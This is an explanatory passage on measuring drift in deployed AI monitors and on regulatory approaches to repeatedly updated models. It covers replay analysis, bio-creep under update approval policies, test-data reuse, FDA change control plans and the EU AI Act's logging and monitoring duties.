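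Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. The March figure for composites below is inferred from the other two, assuming the score on primes stayed the same.

| Correct answers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | about 70% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March snapshot did much better on these composites than on those in the critique, probably because the critique's test set excluded numbers with factors below 30, which are easier to recognise as composite. About two thirds of all composites in the study's range end in 5 or an even digit, and Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 handled such numbers correctly in March. The March snapshot seems to have recognised the easy composites and guessed "prime" for most of the rest.

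By June the model was giving the same answer to almost every question. It also did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. The fall from 84% to 51% was therefore a real loss for anyone who relied on that prompt, although it doesn't prove that the model had lost the underlying ability. The critique rightly distinguishes a model's abilities from its response to a particular prompt. A monitor's operator needs to know how the model responds, because the monitor always uses the same prompt.

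GPT-4's code also seemed to get worse between two openly dated snapshots, with the share that ran directly falling from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites this fall but wrongly describes it as drift without any version change. According to the critique, the newer snapshot had added ordinary text around the code, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

The same mistakes are easy to make with a scam monitor. If the test set contains only known scams, a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect score. The set should also include harmless messages, and both kinds should range from obvious to borderline. The operator should report the rates of missed scams and false alarms separately, and count the replies that the software cannot read. If the software looks for "FLAG" as the first word and an updated model starts its replies with a polite introduction, the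 alerts will stop even though the model still identifies the same scams.

### Replaying last quarter's messages

Suppose a marketplace's monitor flagged 2.0% of messages last quarter and 3.0% this quarter. The operator sends last quarter's logged messages to today's monitor, with the same prompt and threshold, and it flags 2.8% of them.

| | Last quarter's messages | This quarter's messages |
|---|---|---|
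| Last quarter's monitor | 2.0% | Unknown |
| Today's monitor | 2.8% | 3.0% |

The rise of one percentage point then splits into two parts:

3.0 − 2.0 = (2.8 − 2.0) + (3.0 − 2.8) = 0.8 + 0.2

The first part compares two monitors on the same messages, so 0.8 points come from the monitor. The second compares two sets of messages under the same monitor, so 0.2 points come from the messages. This split depends on several assumptions:

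- The replayed messages are all of last quarter's messages or a random sample of them, including those that the monitor did not flag.
- Today's monitor receives the same information as the old one did. If the monitor looks up the sender's account, and the marketplace has since suspended that account, the replay will produce too many flags.
- Today's monitor was in use for the whole of this quarter. If the change came halfway through, the monitor explains only about 0.4 points of the rise and the messages explain 0.6.
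- The senders did not react to the monitor. If scammers reworded their messages because the new monitor had caught them, part of the change in the messages is also an effect of the monitor.

Suppose the old snapshot is still available and flags 2.5% of this quarter's messages, which fills the empty cell. Calculated from that figure, the messages account for 0.5 points and the monitor for the other 0.5. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the new monitor is stricter mainly about a kind of message that was more common last quarter. The operator can report both results, or their average, which attributes 0.65 points to the monitor and 0.35 to the messages. The operator should run the old and new monitors side by side before the provider withdraws the old snapshot, because the cell can't be filled afterward.

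The split shows why flags rose, but not whether the additional flags are correct. The new monitor may be catching scams that the old one missed. To find out, someone has to read a sample of the messages on which the two monitors disagree.

### Variation between runs

Suppose the operator replays a random 10,000 messages. Today's monitor flags 100 that the old one passed and passes 20 that the old one flagged. The net increase is 80 messages, or 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The monitor has clearly become stricter, but the remaining 0.2 points, attributed to changes in the messages, could well be zero. With only 1,000 messages, the margin would be about 0.7 points.

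Some of those 120 decisions might have changed without any update. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it, because the provider's hardware and workload still vary. The operator can measure the remaining variation by running today's monitor twice on the same messages. If the two runs disagree on 30 of the 10,000, roughly 30 of the 120 changed decisions are ordinary variation. A second run is also useful when recording the baseline, because the old model may not be available later.

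Replaying only the flagged messages would bias the result. If 20 of the 200 flagged messages were borderline, with an even chance of being flagged on each run, about ten of them would pass the second time. The replay would leave out borderline messages that passed the first time, some of which would now be flagged, so the monitor would look more lenient even though nothing had changed.

Individual decisions can also change a lot while the average barely moves. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several language models score the same research proposals. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. That was 12 percentage points more than when the same version scored them twice, so about two thirds of the turnover was ordinary variation between runs. Mistral Small 3.2 failed more seriously, giving 93% of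 the proposals the same score while still writing specific comments on each one.

Newer versions were not consistently stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than its predecessor. Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 requests before switching versions, but such a trial can understate the change. The two GPT versions put 12.5% of proposals on different sides of the cut-off in a test of 48, and 33% in a larger set.

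### Labelled cases mixed into the daily work

Replaying a whole quarter is slow and expensive, so an operator may do it only after an alarm. Li proposes a smaller replay that runs continuously. People label a set of cases in advance, and the current monitor rescores one of these cases after every few new ones. The cases and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the monitor's scores and the human labels must come from the monitor.

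In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 labelled cases, one of which was rescored at every fifth position in the stream, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 positions. With 50 labelled cases and one rescored at every twentieth position, it detected the switch in only four runs. On a second dataset, the method detected the same switch in 50 of 60 runs when it used the larger set.

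Rescoring too few cases can also cause a change in the monitor to be mistaken for a change in the product. Li simulated a harsher monitor, which made a good product appear to get worse. With the small set, the alarm about the product usually sounded first. The method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs with the small set, but never with the large one. Labels can also become outdated. If the company changes its definition of a scam, people have to label the cases again.

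### Private messages and incomplete records

Replay requires the original messages, which may contain names, bank details or company secrets. The operator may have promised to delete them after 30 days, and sending them to a provider again may need a new legal basis. One solution is to keep a small random sample with the personal details removed. Removing these details can change the scores, so the operator should run the edited messages through the monitor while the baseline is still current. Otherwise, the operator couldn't separate the effect of the editing from the effect of the update in a later replay.

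Deletion can also make the sample unrepresentative. Investigators often keep flagged messages longer than unflagged ones. If the log retains all of last quarter's flagged messages but only a tenth of the rest, its flag rate will be about 17% even though the true rate was 2%. The operator can correct for this by counting each surviving unflagged message ten times, provided the deletions were random.

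Operators also need to log the full text of the monitor's prompt, the threshold, the settings, and the rule that turns a reply into a flag. Small changes in wording can shift scores more than a new model does. In Li's tests, telling the same model to score more strictly lowered its average scores by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised them by at most 0.07. If a colleague edits the prompt in the same week that the provider updates the model, the operator can separate the two effects only by also replaying cases with the old prompt.

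To track the model version, the operator should record the name requested, any version or fingerprint returned, and the results of regular endpoint checks. *Test Before You Deploy* also proposes a "compatibility gate", an automatic test that blocks an update until it meets set standards or someone reviews it. A gate works when the operator chooses when to switch, as with dated snapshots. With an alias, the new model is already making decisions before anyone can test it, so an alarm from an endpoint check should trigger a replay the same day.

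## Rules for systems updated many times after approval

A compatibility gate tests one update at a time. A regulator who relies on such tests can therefore miss a series of updates that each pass but together make the system much worse.

### Twelve updates that each lose one point

Suppose a diagnostic program classifies 90% of cases correctly when the regulator approves it. The maker releases an update every month, and the regulator accepts any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. Some margin is necessary because no finite test can prove that two versions have exactly the same accuracy. The table shows how low accuracy could fall under this rule and under one that compares every update with the original version.

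| After | Lowest accuracy allowed, compared with the previous version | Lowest accuracy allowed, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 89% |
| 2 months | 88% | 89% |
| 6 months | 84% | 89% |
| 12 months | 78% | 89% |

A loss of twelve points in a year is unlikely if the maker has to prove that each update loses less than a point. Suppose the maker runs the current version and the update on 2,500 new cases every month, and on 4% of them one version is right and the other wrong. With the usual 5% test, an update as good as its predecessor passes about 80% of the time, and one that is a point worse passes 5% of the time. But an update that is half a point worse still passes 34% of the time. If the maker proposes an update like that every month, about four a year pass, and after five years the program has lost about ten points.

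Tested against the original version, the second such update would already be a full point worse, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing. After five years the program would typically have lost about one point.

However, testing updates against the original does not protect later improvements. If good updates raise accuracy to 96%, the rule still allows it to fall to 89%. Comparing each update with every version approved so far prevents this, because the update must then come within one percentage point of the most accurate version.

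### Six approval policies

Each trial in a series can show that a new drug is not much worse than the previous one, yet the last drug can be far worse than the first. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical software. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

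The paper compared six policies for approving updates. One approved every update, and another approved none. Two used an ordinary 5% significance test to compare each update with either the current version or the original. The last two compared each update with every version approved so far, and also limited how many mistakes the policy could make over time.

One of these last two policies limits the bad approval count. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in a window of 15 review periods, which is at most one every 75 periods on average, or about one every six years with monthly reviews. It does this by dividing an error allowance of 0.2 among all the tests in the window, which leaves roughly 0.013 for each instead of the usual 0.05. Once a test leaves the window,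 its share can be used again.

The other policy limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements. A maker who shows that a version is clearly better than the last proven improvement earns a larger allowance for later tests.

The table gives sensitivity in four simulations, each run 50 times. The first two columns are for the version in use at the end of a run. The other two give the average over the whole run, which is lower if a policy is slow to approve good updates.

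| Policy | Updates get steadily worse (final) | Updates improve and worsen in turn (final) | Retraining on growing data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | – | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
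| Limit the bad approval ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures took turns. Each trade was acceptable, but any two in a row cost 1.25 points on both measures. The policy that looked only at the current version approved about nine updates and lost seven points of sensitivity. (The study leaves out the approve-everything policy here because it always ended with a useless model.)

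Comparing updates with the original worked well in the first simulation but badly in the second, where the updates soon became much better than the original. Almost any new version then passed, including ones far worse than the version in use. The two policies with error limits did well in both simulations.

Their drawback appears in the last two columns. When the maker only retrained on more data, the policy that limited the bad approval count approved about two updates, while the approve-everything policy adopted 38, most of them harmless or better. Average sensitivity was therefore ten points lower than with the approve-everything policy, but only one or two points lower than with the ordinary tests. By the end of the run, all five updating policies had reached about 95%, because a maker who keeps improving a model eventually proposes one whose advantage is obvious. The study's text reports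 a 4% gap between the final models under the bad-approval-ratio and current-version policies when improvements were large, but its table shows almost none.

These guarantees hold only while the ranking of versions stays roughly the same. In a fifth simulation, the proposed updates were worse on average but better at certain times. The policy that limited bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also argues that such methods control errors only if the data come from one unchanging source. Operators update surveillance systems mainly because of drift, the condition under which these guarantees are weakest.

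### Fifty attempts at one test set

Each monthly test in the opening example used new cases. Labelled medical data are expensive, so developers are tempted to test every update on the same cases. Some updates then pass because they happen to suit those cases. If developers build on these updates, the test score rises while real performance stays the same or falls.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated an extreme case of reusing test data. They started with a model that no change could improve. A simulated developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, learned only whether each one passed, and went further in the same direction after each pass. With an ordinary test at the 10% significance level for each change, the procedure approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, the model's estimated AUROC,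 the measure of ranking used for the sepsis models, had risen by at least 0.02, although its true AUROC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

Few real developers try to exploit the test as this one did, but an honest developer who drops the ideas that fail and pursues those that pass is doing something similar. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defines test data as data never shown to the algorithm during training. Developers can follow that definition strictly and still fit the model to the test set, because they have seen the results. The frozen attack datasets recommended for malware detectors have the same weakness if developers look at the scores every week.

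The Bonferroni correction would have to cover every test that could occur. Each pass or failure can lead the developer to propose a different next version, so 15 rounds allow for 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a total error rate of 10% among them leaves about 0.0003% for each test, which is so strict that many good updates fail.

Feng and colleagues developed methods that waste less of the allowance. When an update passes, they transfer its share to later tests, and they also account for the similarity between successive versions' predictions. In a simulation that tested 15 updates on the same 800 cases, the Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average and the best new method approved 5.5. The resulting models had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. The new methods also did better, though by a smaller margin, with models that predict falls in blood pressure from intensive-care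 records.

The best method required the developer to specify the model's likely updates in advance. The closer the real updates stayed to that plan, the easier it was for good ones to pass.

### The FDA's change control plans

American device law also rewards planning. Normally a maker has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the agency to authorise a set of future changes together with the device, in a predetermined change control plan. The current recommendations are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

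1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected effect on performance. It states how often updates will occur, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will receive the same one. A maker could propose separate versions for different hospitals, much as hospitals train Epic's second sepsis model on their own records.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
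3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. These can include improving a device's measured performance, accepting new kinds of input, and extending its use to a particular group of patients. If the maker follows the protocol, it records a planned change internally and releases it without a new submission. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan. A planned change that misses its pass mark will probably need a new authorisation before release. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction.

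The FDA can legally require makers to report when a device does not work as intended under its plan. The agency also wants makers to state on labels that updates may change the device's performance, and to describe each update, the data behind it and the current results.

Whether a plan prevents bio-creep depends largely on its pass marks. A plan would stop the twelve-point loss if it required every update to match the originally authorised version, but not if it required each update to match only the previous version.

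Many devices reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device had a change control plan, the law sets the baseline for comparison as the version from before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared a later submission that includes those changes, the changed device can serve as the standard for the next one, so the baseline can move with each clearance. The FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made under a plan were adequate, although it does ask for a summary of them and of the device's current performance. A reviewer could use that summary to compare the device with its first authorised version.

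FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for advice issued in September, asks what makers and hospitals measure after a device is released, where they get their data, what triggers a closer look, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The agency was most interested in methods already used at scale with patients or health workers. It observed that tests on past data can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. The request proposed no rules, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

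### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. The list includes remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and several police uses, such as assessing the risk that a person will offend. Four of the duties are relevant to drift.

**Logging.** Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced each match, and the people who checked the result. An operator could use such a log to count false alerts but not missed people, because it need not include faces that failed to match. The Metropolitan Police's log has the same limitation. The Act lets companies and police forces delete logs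 after six months unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer. An operator who keeps logs for only six months can't compare this winter's with last winter's.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The rule would have closely fitted the simulated drug patrols in Oakland had it applied there. However, it may not cover software that only ranks streets, as PredPol did, because the police entries in Annex III concern risks to or from individual people.

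**Changes determined in advance.** Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed police uses, the provider makes this assessment itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Like the American plan, this rule does not specify which version each update has to match. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and a police force could treat that figure as a fixed baseline.

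**Monitoring after sale.** Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces. A supplier of face recognition may therefore never see the cases it would need to detect a decline in performance, which leaves much of the monitoring to the police force.

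None of these four duties applies to police systems yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them for the uses in Annex III, including law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original date was 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people. The Act does not apply to British police forces.

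The rules for older systems may discourage updates. Under the text adopted in 2024, the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier can therefore avoid them by leaving an old design unchanged, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### No agreed baselines or thresholds

Neither the American guidance nor the European law sets a numerical limit on drift. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found little agreement among practitioners. The report, published by the US standards institute as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers.

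Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. They also asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how drift monitoring should work when operators intervene quickly in response to it. On timing, one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked who is responsible for fixing a problem once a monitor has found it. Rao and colleagues list several obstacles, including missing ground truth, the cost of tracking a system for years, and suppliers who release new versions faster than customers can check them.

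The report collects opinions and does not test any method. Its short passage on baselines and thresholds relies on a few workshop remarks and cites no studies. It also concentrates on generative AI, where a correct answer is often harder to define than in fraud or sepsis detection. So it is good evidence that practitioners lack common guidance, but weaker evidence that nobody knows how to set a threshold. An operator can already derive one from a tolerable false alarm rate, as CUSUM users do, or from a tolerable rise in errors. Regulators have not settled how large a rise to tolerate or which starting point to measure it from.

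### Freezing a model or letting it change

Some people would avoid the problem by freezing the model before approval. In *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk*, an interviewee named Julia defends this practice for medical devices. She argues that if an algorithm keeps changing its solutions without human intervention, nobody can check what is happening or why, which she considers a huge potential risk. Freezing also makes monitoring easier, because if the model, its software and its threshold stay the same, a change in its alerts must come from the people, the sensors or the data.

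A locked model can still drift because its surroundings change. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes a dilemma for regulators: approving systems that keep learning may expose patients to risks that develop later, while approving only locked ones gives up much of what machine learning could do for patients. In the retraining simulation by Feng and colleagues, the locked model's sensitivity stayed at 57%, while the updated models reached about 95%. That gap overstates the benefit of updating a mature product, because the first model in the simulation had learned from only about 20 patients.

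Companies may also update products for commercial reasons. Feng and colleagues point out that drug makers have used trivial changes to extend patents, to sell a supposedly improved product, and to make comparison harder for competitors. Software is much easier to change than a drug, so a regulator has reason to ask for evidence that an update helps, as well as evidence that it does no great harm.

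Julia's objection is strongest against systems that change themselves without human checks, and much weaker against a retrained model that people test on new cases before release. For most surveillance systems, retraining with such tests seems better than a permanent freeze. Feng and colleagues suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic approval policy in between. At each review, the experts could run the first approved version and the current one on the same new cases to measure the total loss in performance that two years of monthly comparisons might have allowed.
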